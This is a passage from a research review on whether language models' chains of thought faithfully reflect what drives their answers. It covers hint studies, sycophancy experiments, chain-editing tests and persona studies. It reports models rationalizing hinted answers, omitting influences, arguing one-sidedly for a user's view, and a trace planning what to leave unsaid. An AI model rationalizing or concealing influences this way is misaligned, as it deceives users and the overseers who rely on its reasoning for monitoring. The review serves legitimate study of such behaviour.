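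Chance also affects the consistency result most, because that hint moved only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the unethical hint. Young ran each unhinted question once and counted every move to the target as influence. The runs used a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next piece of text each time, but Young concedes that models run through an outside provider may still not give exactly repeatable results. When only the order of the options changed, 186 answers moved, which gives a rough idea of how many might move by chance. If a similar number moved by chance under every hint, the acknowledgement rate for consistency would rise from about 36% to 50%, and the rate for unethical hints from about 79% to 84%. Consistency would still have the lowest rate, but the gap would be smaller.

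Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Some of this range arises because different hints worked on different models. About three-quarters of the hints that worked on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale were grader or unethical hints, the types that models acknowledge most. When Young gives the five hint types equal weight, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate drops to 74.6%, while Seed-1.6-Flash's stays at 39.8%. The number of parameters a model uses predicted very little of the variation.

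Averages also obscure large differences in how often a single model acknowledges different types of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints that changed its answer but only 24.2% of the professor hints that did, so calling it candid or evasive without specifying the type of hint would be misleading.

### When does a mention count?

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' 39%. Young's hints are more explicit, and Young used a version of the model released in late May 2025, after Chen and colleagues published. The two studies also judged the chains differently, which alone can change the rate substantially.

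Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to measure how often the same 10,276 chains of thought acknowledged the hint. The simplest method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and gave a rate of 74.4%. The second ran the same search, then passed the chains without a match to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every chain by whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which gave 69.7%. The choice of method alone therefore changed the rate by up to 12.9 percentage points.

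The gap was far larger for the professor's hint, with a rate of 97.3% under the search-and-panel method and 53.9% under Sonnet. They disagreed on 885 of the 2,034 chains, and in all but two of these, Sonnet rejected an acknowledgement that the other method accepted. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between judges, was 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

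Young gives an example where the two disagree. A model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis of the chemistry, it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet does not, because the chain presents the analysis, rather than the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer.

Young considers both readings defensible, and the choice depends on the purpose. Any mention of the hint is useful when screening chains for outside influence, because it shows where to look. But Sonnet's reading is better for detecting rationalization. Every chain in the set comes from a question that the model answered differently without the hint. If the professor's opinion caused the change, "I also arrive at B" is misleading because it implies that the opinion made no difference.

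The phrase search can also be too strict. One model wrote that D seemed the most consistent with the "expected format", after a tag in the prompt had marked D as correct. The search found no mention of the tag, while Sonnet classified the phrase as an indirect reference to it. That seems generous, because a reader who hadn't seen the prompt wouldn't know what the phrase referred to.

The choice of method changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the search-and-panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. There are no human judgments to check either ranking against. Young also removed the middle of any chain over 8,000 characters before Sonnet judged it. For OLMo-3-7B, whose median chain was 3,818 tokens (short pieces of text, typically about four characters each in English), this would cut out roughly half of a typical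 chain. If a model acknowledged the hint only in the missing part, it would be counted as not having acknowledged it.

These problems make small differences between published rates nearly meaningless. The basic finding still holds, because even under the most lenient method, more than one in six influenced chains don't acknowledge the influence. Zaman and Srivastava object that such chains may be incomplete rather than false. Testing that requires a different kind of experiment, in which researchers alter the written reasoning.

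### The reasoning trace and the final answer

Reasoning models produce a reasoning trace, which contains the long chain of thought, and an answer text, which is the reply to the user. *Lie to Me* roughly compares the two by searching them for words related to each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Averaged over the 12 models, such words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the answers.

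Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases in which a model had followed the hint by where these words appeared:

| Where words related to the hint appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

All the models were instructed to think step by step and then give the final answer as a single letter, so a model that reasons about the hint in its trace and then replies "B" has followed instructions. Its reply is therefore not good evidence that it hid the hint from the user, although Young's first paper describes the acknowledgement as "suppressed". GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is the most extreme case in the data, with words related to the hint in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. In the example Young prints, its whole answer is the letter B, which contains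 no explanation that could be false.

Answering with only a letter was the most common pattern among the models with the widest gaps, though it doesn't account for every case. Answers that contain an explanation are usually short summaries that leave out most of the trace. The word search is also crude, because it counts "source" as a sign of the metadata hint and "evaluation" as a sign of the grader hint, and either word could easily appear by accident in a trace several thousand tokens long. Some models also ran out of space before finishing their answers, although Young estimates that this changed the overall figure by at most 3 points.

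Stronger evidence comes from answers that give reasons that are missing from the trace. In one question about diabetic patients with catheters, an unethical hint pointed to D, the claim that these patients are less likely to have mineral deposits form on the catheter. DeepSeek-R1's trace recognized a good medical reason for B, that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth. Its answer instead defended D, arguing that diabetes makes urine more dilute, with fewer minerals. According to Young, this argument appeared nowhere in the trace. This is a clear example of rationalization that a reader could not detect from the answer alone.

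Young also found a trace in which GPT-OSS-120B planned not to "explicitly state 'D is false'" in its final reasoning, "to avoid confusion". He considers this direct evidence that the model was planning what to conceal. The trace shows the model deciding to leave out an objection to its own answer, but the quoted words are not about hiding the hint. Young chose such examples from a little over 60 cases, mostly to illustrate different patterns, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

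Whatever causes the gap, someone who reads only the answers will miss most of the hints that the traces mention. In the 11.8% of cases where neither the trace nor the answer contained a related word, reading more carefully may help if the model paraphrased the hint. Otherwise, the remaining option is to look for the hint's influence in the model's activations.

### Arguing for the user's opinion

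Researchers call the professor hint in these experiments "sycophancy", although the professor is a third party. In ordinary use, the pressure more often comes from users who say what they think. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two by adding either the user's own guess ("I think the answer might be...") or a Stanford professor's suggestion to questions. They used about 3,000 questions with correct answers and about 3,000 without, such as everyday moral dilemmas. They also varied whether the model answered immediately or reasoned in writing first.

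The table shows how often six models gave up a correct answer for the suggested wrong one:

| Model | User's guess, immediate answer | User's guess, written reasoning | Professor, immediate answer | Professor, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
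| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Written reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, some of them much less. It made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more sycophantic, and also did so on questions the model had originally got wrong, where its sycophancy rate rose from 37% to 57% when the suggestion came from the professor. The professor's suggestions usually had more influence than the user's, although Llama-3.1-8B followed the user's at least as often when it reasoned in writing. All the models were more sycophantic on questions without a correct answer.

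These models are old by current standards, and only o3-mini is a reasoning model. The exception still shows that writing out the reasoning doesn't always protect against sycophancy. A model can use its chain of thought to work out the right answer or to build a case for the suggested one.

Feng and colleagues looked at how three of the models justified their answers when they did follow the suggestion. On questions with a correct answer, the chain most often supported another option, or none, and then suddenly concluded in favour of the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions without a correct answer, the chains mostly listed the advantages of the suggested option and ignored its drawbacks.

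Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces sycophancy but "masks" what remains. Their results support this better for some questions than for others. An abrupt change of conclusion hides sycophancy poorly, because a reader who follows the argument will notice that it doesn't lead to the answer. One-sidedness is harder to notice, since every sentence may be true. But a model may also argue one-sidedly for an opinion it reached without pressure. The reported breakdown covers only the sycophantic chains, not responses to neutral prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the one-sidedness comes from the suggestion.

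Readers also can't rely on style to tell whether a model was under pressure, because chains of thought written under pressure were about the same as neutral ones in length, vocabulary, sentence structure and emotional tone. Even when written reasoning kept a model from giving a sycophantic answer, the chain usually didn't mention the suggestion. Chains therefore often omit the user's opinion, whether or not the model gives in to it.

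Reasoning before answering may not leave users better informed, even when it reduces the number of bad answers. Gemma-2-9B followed the professor on half of the questions when it answered immediately and on about a quarter when it reasoned first. The user gets about half as many bad answers, but each now comes with an argument. If the arguments made users more than twice as likely to accept a bad answer, users would accept more bad answers than before. Feng and colleagues didn't test how people respond to the reasoning, so their experiment can't show which effect is larger.

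Similar patterns appear in questions about images. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) pressured five models on four sets of these questions and checked both the answers and the reasoning for sycophancy. The highest rate of sycophantic reasoning was 95.7%, on pathology images when the pressure continued over several turns. The researchers then replaced the pressured reasoning with reasoning the same model had written without pressure. On a reasoning-heavy task, this restored most of the answers the model had abandoned.

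In that task, changing the reasoning changed the answer, so the user's pressure seems to have worked at least partly through the arguments the model wrote. That makes the chains closer to motivated reasoning than to purely post-hoc reasoning. The experiment doesn't show that the model was undecided when it began to write, though. It may have leaned towards the user's answer while remaining open to a good argument against it.

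### When the user argues back

Multiple-choice tests make sycophancy easy to count, but people often argue with models instead. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models on 38 disputed claims, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. Simulated users with different views either asked for the model's opinion directly or argued for their own side. The study classed a model as sycophantic on a topic if its position mirrored the user's. The median model was sycophantic on 50.0% of topics when users asked directly and on 78.9% when they argued.

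High rates of sycophancy are evidently not inevitable in language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user on only 5.3% of topics when asked directly and 7.9% when the user argued, and it often pushed back. Kimi K2 was the only model that became less sycophantic when the user argued, with its rate falling from 31.6% to 23.7%.

However, the 78.9% figure probably overstates the problem. A user who argues for a claim gives reasons as well as an opinion, and a fair-minded listener who hears only one side's reasons may well move towards that side. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a definition of sycophancy that allows for this. The user must express a view, the model must move towards it, and the move must come at the expense of accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. Agreement with whichever side the user takes meets the first two conditions, but it meets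 the third only if the model gave the user's arguments more weight than they deserved.

*MillStone* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the arguments, because it keeps the prompt neutral and adds arguments on a disputed issue without attributing them to the user. Models often changed their stance here too, although every model given the full test kept its stance on some issues despite one-sided arguments. Some arguments backfired, such as one-sided arguments against a TikTok ban, which produced a 12.2% shift in favour of the ban.

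A researcher could test this directly by giving a model the same arguments twice, once in a neutral document and once from a user who clearly believes them. Any extra shift in the model's answer in the second case would come from the user's opinion. The researcher could then check whether the model's explanation mentions that opinion or presents the shift as the model's own assessment of the evidence. This would extend the paired-prompt design to the kind of conversation where rationalization is hardest to spot.

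## Removing or altering the written reasoning

A hint test checks whether a model's reasoning mentions an influence, but not whether the reasoning affected the answer. The chain of thought may have led the model to its answer, or the model might have given the same answer whatever it wrote. To find out which, researchers remove or alter the chain and see whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the chain

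Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of these experiments at Anthropic and reported them in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

In one experiment, researchers cut each chain of thought short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer at that point. If the answer stops changing after the second sentence, the later sentences probably didn't help to produce it.

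In another test, they put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owned at least four, and asked what share of the whole population owned at least four. The model originally calculated 7.2%, correctly. When its reasoning said 20% instead of 24%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using the written reasoning.

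They also replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. Longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, so a chain might improve accuracy even if its content were irrelevant. The dots brought no improvement, which suggests that the content mattered. But that result may depend on training. Barez and colleagues cite later work by Jacob Pfau and others, who trained models to use dots to solve problems they couldn't solve without them.

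The model's reliance on its chain varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Without a chain, the model already answered between 82% and 96% of the science questions correctly, but only 28% of the algebra problems. A set of logic questions showed the second-highest reliance, but writing a chain raised accuracy on them by only about one percentage point.

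If removing or altering the written reasoning changes a model's answer, the text had some effect, unless the edit simply disrupted the model. An unchanged answer shows that the model could do without the original text, but it may still have used it the first time, just as someone who adds up a bill on paper might get the same total in her head. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning, so they could not check their tests against it.

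### Larger models and easier questions

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure: how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, chains made less difference for larger models and for easier sums. The researchers had expected this, because a model that can already predict the answer has less need to work it out in writing.

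Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar trends in open models, but also a flaw in the measure. A weak model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so it appears not to use its reasoning when it just can't do the task.

They corrected the original score by shuffling the answer options and dividing the score by how often the model picked the same letter before and after shuffling. Suppose two models never change their answers after writing a chain, so both have an original score of 1. One always picks A, so its corrected score is 1/1 = 1. The other always picks the correct answer, wherever it appears. With four options, that answer keeps the same letter about a quarter of the time, so the model's corrected score is about 1/0.25 = 4.

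After the correction, the smallest models no longer looked especially unfaithful, although larger Llama 2 models still relied on their written reasoning less than smaller ones did. The corrected score also rose with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would mean that either perfectly predicts the other), so Bentham and colleagues doubt that the score measures faithfulness. The correction itself may cause part of this correlation, because it gives the highest scores to models that can answer without reasoning.

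The trend with size is best read as evidence about whether models need the written steps, since a step can be correct even when the model doesn't need it, as in the square-root example. Barez and colleagues discuss the related view that on hard enough problems, the chain is a necessary part of the computation, so researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

How much a model relies on its chain depends on its training as well as its size. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied analytical and commonsense questions, on which a chain often adds little or no accuracy. Distilled reasoning models, which learn by imitating another reasoning model's output, relied heavily on their chains, while other reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned models often used theirs post hoc. Distilled models may learn to write out steps they can't carry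 out internally, or they may just learn to follow whatever they have written. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that a chain could influence the answer without faithfully reflecting the model's reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can also be more fragile than its answer. When researchers fix the answer a model has given, ask for its reasoning, and make tiny changes to the input, the model often keeps the correct answer but writes inconsistent or nonsensical reasoning. This happens more on multi-step and commonsense tasks than on logical ones, and grading only the answers would miss it. But because the model already has the answer when it writes its reasoning, these tests measure how well it justifies answers more than how it reaches them.

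### When tests disagree about the same chain

In a paper published in December 2025 and later revised, Zaman and Srivastava asked whether chains of thought that fail a hint test also fail these other tests. They began with three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, a metadata tag, and black squares that marked the correct options in the prompt's examples and the suggested option in the question.

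For every combination of model, questions and hint, at least about 80% of the chains of thought did not acknowledge a hint that had changed the answer. When the hint was the tag or the squares, nearly all of them failed to acknowledge it. The researchers then ran two more tests on only the chains that had failed.

In one test, the researchers replaced the chain of thought with three dots, left the hint in the prompt, and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains counted as faithful. Among the small models with a reasonably large sample, the highest rate was 61%, for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-squares hint on one set of science questions.

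For the other, they used a method developed by Martin Tutek and colleagues to make the model *unlearn* one reasoning step. The method adjusts the model's parameters to make it less likely to write that step, while disturbing its other behaviour as little as possible. They then asked the question again without a chain. A chain passed if unlearning at least one of its steps changed the answer. More than half of the testable chains from Llama-3.2-3B passed on every set of questions and with every hint. Gemma-3-4B did much worse. On one set of questions with the professor's hint, none of its 83 chains passed.

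Replacing the chain of thought tests whether the model uses the text it wrote, whereas unlearning a step tests whether the model uses the knowledge in that step, even when it writes no reasoning. A chain written after the answer was fixed could therefore pass the unlearning test if it happened to state facts the model had used to reach the answer.

Some chains will also pass the unlearning test by chance, because a chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. On the largest set of science questions, with the professor's hint, unlearning a step changed Gemma's answers to about 7.5% of unrelated questions. If each step had that chance of changing the answer by accident, a five-step chain would pass about 1 − 0.925⁵ = 32% of the time. Gemma's actual pass rate was 34%, so its result could be mostly noise. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same calculation gives 11%, far below its pass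 rate of 65%.

The researchers repeated the hint and dots tests on two larger models. These are the results for 500 science questions:

| Model and hint | Answers switched to the hint | Hint not acknowledged | Of those, answer changed when dots replaced the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, professor | 174 | 120 (69%) | 15 of 120 (13%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, tag | 488 | 471 (97%) | 1 of 471 (0.2%) |
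| Llama-3.3-70B, squares | 6 | 6 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Qwen-3-32B, professor | 84 | 55 (65%) | 31 of 55 (56%) |
| Qwen-3-32B, tag | 156 | 147 (94%) | 36 of 146 (25%) |
| Qwen-3-32B, squares | 65 | 65 (100%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |

Llama's response to the tag looks almost entirely post hoc. The tag alone was enough to produce the hinted answer in all but one of the 471 cases, so the arguments Llama wrote were unnecessary. Qwen usually needed its chain to reach the answer the squares suggested, but none of those chains acknowledged the squares, so they hardly count as faithful. The squares may have led Qwen to write a slanted argument, which then produced the answer.

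### How a hint can work through reasoning that never names it

In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model had to say whether a coin could be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, it wrote that the coin would meet a lot of resistance and probably sink, and answered no. When the prompt said that a professor favoured yes, it wrote that mercury flows easily and would carry the coin along, and answered yes without mentioning the professor.

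Causal mediation analysis separates the influence that a hint has through the chain from the influence it has directly. Let *x* be the original prompt and *c* the chain the model writes for it, and let *x′* and *c′* be the prompt with the hint and the chain written for that. The researchers mix these prompts and chains and measure *p*, the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

- Direct effect = *p*(*x′*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*). The hint is in the prompt, but the chain is the original one.
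- Indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c′*) − *p*(*x*, *c*). The hint is gone, but the chain is the one it produced.

The direct and indirect effects are both averages over many questions. In the coin example, suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and chain (these numbers are invented). Adding the professor to the prompt but keeping the old chain raises the probability to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Using the original prompt with the new chain gives 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. Here the professor influenced the answer more through the chain, which never mentioned him, than directly through the prompt.

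With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains never acknowledged the hint. The direct effect was generally larger with the tag, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the squares. This makes sense because a tag gives the answer away, while a visual pattern is subtler. The chains also had their effect partly by making the other options less likely. Qwen-3-32B was an exception, because its chains made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was a tag.

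These results suggest that some chains that omit a hint are not purely post hoc. But they may overstate how much the arguments matter, because the chains that Zaman and Srivastava print end by stating an answer. If lines such as "the answer is A" stayed in during the test, the model could have copied the answer without using the argument above it. Lanham and colleagues noticed this problem in their paraphrasing experiment and avoided it by rewording only the beginning of each chain.

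### One candid chain among many

If a chain omits a hint only because it has to leave most things out, further attempts might include the hint. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains for each question. Of these, *n* switched to the hinted answer, and *c* of those acknowledged the hint (*c* here is a number, not a chain). Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* chains picked at random from the *n* acknowledges it:

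faithful@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. Suppose 10 chains switched, one of them acknowledges the hint, and someone picks 5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, C(9, 5) = 126 leave out the one that acknowledges the hint, so faithful@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

With the professor's hint, the measure reached about 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the tag and the squares, it barely changed for most models but rose steadily for Qwen-3-32B. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise under the professor's hint as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

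However, a user normally reads only one chain. In the example with 10 chains, that chain has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, and generating four more chains doesn't change that chance.

Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that their measure cherry-picks favourable chains. They reply that a steady rise doesn't fit with models acknowledging hints at random, and that random acknowledgement would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. Neither reply works. If each chain independently had a 10% chance of acknowledging the hint, faithful@16 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If the chance were 0.1%, it would be under 2%. Random acknowledgement would therefore produce a steep curve for the professor hint and a nearly flat one for the tag hint, if models mention tags very rarely.

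A rising faithful@k curve shows that a model can acknowledge the hint in one chain and omit it in another when answering the same question. If it always acknowledged the hint on a tenth of the questions and never on the others, faithful@k would stay at 0.1 however many chains it wrote. This variation is useful to an auditor, who can generate 16 chains and read them all.

Errors by the language model that judged the chains could also inflate the curve. It agreed with human labels on 80% of a 100-chain sample. The reported error rates imply that it found 14 acknowledgements where humans found 16, so its overall rate was about right. But it wrongly found acknowledgements in 9 of the 84 chains that humans considered silent. If such errors were independent, a set of 16 silent chains would contain at least one false acknowledgement about 84% of the time. The errors are probably not independent,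 but Gemma's score of 0.9 still needs checking with a better judge. The dots and unlearning results are safer, because they persisted when the researchers kept only chains with no words related to the hint.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues reply briefly to Zaman and Srivastava, accepting that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but saying that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They address the objection more fully in their definitions. They call a chain "causal" if its steps measurably affect later steps and the answer. They consider faithfulness a stricter standard because it also requires the chain to include all the important causes. A chain that carries a hint's influence without naming the hint can therefore be causal without being faithful. They still consider such a chain useful because a reader can at least trust that the steps shown contributed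 to the answer.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Much of their dispute is over what to call a chain of thought that affects the answer but doesn't mention the hint. Lack of space is a weak explanation for the omission, because mentioning the hint would take only one sentence.

Whether the hint influences the answer through the chain or bypasses the chain still matters in practice. If the argument about mercury produced the answer, pointing out a mistake in that argument may change the answer. But if the hint was enough by itself, as the tag was for Llama-3.3-70B, the model may just write another argument for the same conclusion.

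Barez and colleagues also think it is fair to hold models to a higher standard than people, who rationalize too. In critical settings, what people say can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents, while users often accept a model's chain of thought without checking it. Training can also teach models to hide their objectives, and researchers can inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

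### Testing the reasoning can change how the model uses it

Every test that edits a chain assumes that the model treats the edited chain much as it would have treated the original. Kang, Musker and colleagues (*Schrödinger's CoT*, 2026) found reason to doubt this. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. They chose this task because the model might be able to do it without written steps.

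For 111 + 435, a typical chain adds 400 to get 511 and then continues with 511 + 30 = 541. The researchers changed the second 511 to 611. If the model relied on that number, it should write 641. Across five steps in 256 such problems, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. At a step where it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time.

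Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half, the model had determined its answer independently of the chain. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the edits left most of the chain intact. A model given "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30" can go back to the correct 511, in which case it is still using its written reasoning.

When the researchers let the model continue freely after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 73% of a hand-labelled sample of 60 chains and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In another 23%, it reached the correct answer without mentioning the error, either by ignoring its written steps or by inventing extra steps to make them fit. In one case, it justified the correct total for 252 + 175 by writing 252 + 500 − 325. This looks like rationalization, but the researchers' edit prompted it, so it isn't evidence that the model rationalizes when its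 reasoning hasn't been edited.

A further experiment suggests how an edit might change the model's method. Language models process text through a series of layers, and the researchers altered the number at different layers instead of in the text. For the step they studied most closely, changes at layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model follow the altered number, while earlier or later changes mostly left its output unchanged. They propose that the early layers detect inconsistencies, which lets the model avoid using an inconsistent number, and that a change in the middle layers comes too late to be detected but early enough to affect the result.

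If this is right, a model could rely on its written steps in normal use but stop relying on them when someone plants an error. Tests that insert mistakes would then make reasoning look more post hoc than it is. Causal mediation is less affected because it uses only chains that the model wrote itself, which contain no planted contradictions. But it still pairs some chains with prompts they weren't written for, and the model may respond to that mismatch too.

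## Assigned personas and human experiments repeated on models

Hints and edited chains push a model towards one particular answer. Much of the human research studied a broader bias, in which people favour a conclusion because of who they are or how they live, as women who drank a lot of coffee did when they read that caffeine was dangerous. A prompt can assign a model an identity or role, called a persona, and researchers have used personas to look for motivated reasoning in models. Others have repeated psychology experiments with a model in place of the participants, without assigning it a persona.

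### Personas that lower test scores

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave models 19 personas, such as a religious person or a lifelong Republican, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, law and medicine. Their main model was a 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. When told to be a physically disabled person or a religious person, it scored at least 35% lower, in relative terms, than when told to be simply a human. For the religious persona, the relative drop in college chemistry was 69%.

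When asked directly, the model rejected the idea that disability affects mathematical ability. But in the role of a disabled person, it refused to solve a problem that it solved correctly as an able-bodied person, and it cited the disability as the reason. Such refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors. The claimed inability is false, but a reader can at least see that the persona affected the answer. The other errors looked like ordinary mistakes. The model would have made some of them without the persona, but its written reasoning didn't show which ones the persona caused.

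The instructions partly encouraged these low scores. One version told the model that its responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and the other two also told it to stay in character. The scores therefore reflect the model's stereotypes of the disabled or religious people it was asked to imitate, since being religious doesn't make chemistry harder, but they aren't evidence of motivated reasoning toward a particular answer. Adding a line like "don't make stereotypical assumptions" did little to help. GPT-4-Turbo scored lower with 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old.

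### Personas that change how a model treats evidence

Later studies tested for motivated reasoning more directly. Saloni Dash and colleagues gave models political and demographic personas, had them judge headlines and numerical evidence, and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the work as showing that traits such as political affiliation and gender can bias a model in ways that resemble motivated reasoning.

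In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) asked models to summarize court decisions for different legal roles, including judges, prosecutors and attorneys. They checked which facts and parts of the court's reasoning each summary included, and how favourably it portrayed the people involved. The models selected material that fit the role, even when the prompt also asked for balance.

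Every sentence in a summary slanted toward a role may be true, as with the one-sided answers to moral dilemmas that Feng and colleagues found. Whether the slant is a fault depends on what the reader expects. A prosecutor who asks for a prosecutor's summary may want the facts that matter to the prosecution, but the same summary misleads someone who also asked for balance. Cho and colleagues worry that models could start inferring a user's role from earlier conversations and slanting summaries to fit it. The user would then have no role instruction to alert them to the slant.

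### Four political studies without a persona

Pate and colleagues removed the persona. They took four American studies of political motivated reasoning, published between 2013 and 2016 with 8,558 participants in total, and gave ten models the same information and questions. Each study tried to push some participants towards their own side and others towards accuracy:

| Policies | Push towards a side | Push towards accuracy | Conditions |
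|---|---|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | Participants expect to justify their party affiliation | Participants expect to justify their opinion | 15 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicized claims about the science | Warnings, corrections and requests to be even-handed | 12 |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | A description of the parties as polarized | No polarization | 26 |
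| Tax cuts and an education bill | Polarization, and the policy's importance to the participant | Neither of these, and no party endorsement | 20 |

The researchers scaled down the samples and planned to collect 3,574 responses from each model across the 73 conditions. They then checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people had the same effect on the models.

To measure this, they used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Take every possible pair of conditions. A pair is concordant if people and the model both showed more support in the same one of the two, and discordant if they disagreed. Ignoring ties,

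τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Four conditions form six pairs. If people and the model agree on the order of five and disagree on one, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means opposite rankings.

Pate and colleagues found no strong positive correlation for any model. The highest tau was 0.529, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, which means it ordered roughly three-quarters of the pairs as people did. Tau is usually lower than the more familiar Pearson correlation, and for normally distributed data, a tau of 0.53 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.74. But this was the best of 22 results, and only two others were significantly above zero. On the tax and education proposals, no model scored above 0.22.

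Testing each model on each study should have produced 40 results, but 18 are missing because the models declined to answer too often. Pate and colleagues excluded a model from a study if it failed to give more than 10% of the expected answers in any condition. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B have results for all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has none.

These refusals were concentrated in particular conditions. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku declined only in the conditions that pushed people towards their party, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most when there was no push. In the study of drilling and the DREAM Act, most of the affected models declined in the control conditions, which gave them no arguments. A model that refuses to give an opinion on immigration may be behaving as its developer intended, but excluding such models leaves a sample of those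 that most readily take sides.

A further test largely resolves the concern about missing data. When the researchers asked the five non-reasoning models to explain themselves before answering, the models mostly stopped refusing. With 17 of 20 cells filled, the match with people was no better. The highest tau was 0.384, and the only significant one was negative.

The choice of models is a more lasting limitation. Almost all were small or cheap members of their families, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, or open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

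Tau also measures more than motivated reasoning, because the 73 conditions differ in topic and argument strength as well as in how they push participants. A model could get a low score because its answers favor oil drilling less than Americans' did in 2013, or because it rates arguments differently. A direct test would compare only the conditions that differ in motivation, to see whether the push towards a party changed the model's answers.

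Another of Pate and colleagues' measures may reveal more about rationalization. In the two studies that asked for ratings of the arguments, they checked whether support for a policy was higher in conditions where the supporting arguments were rated better than the opposing ones. In people, the correlation (tau) was 0.788 in one study and 0.904 in the other. Most models were well below this, but asking GPT-4o mini for reasons raised its correlation from 0.526 to 0.79 in one study and from 0.388 to 0.652 in the other. Pate and colleagues suggest that giving reasons may help a model incorporate the arguments. A model that has written out a case for a policy may also rate the arguments to fit that case. The human results are ambiguous in the same way, since people who already like a policy tend to find the case for it convincing.

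### Role-play or a bias of the model's own?

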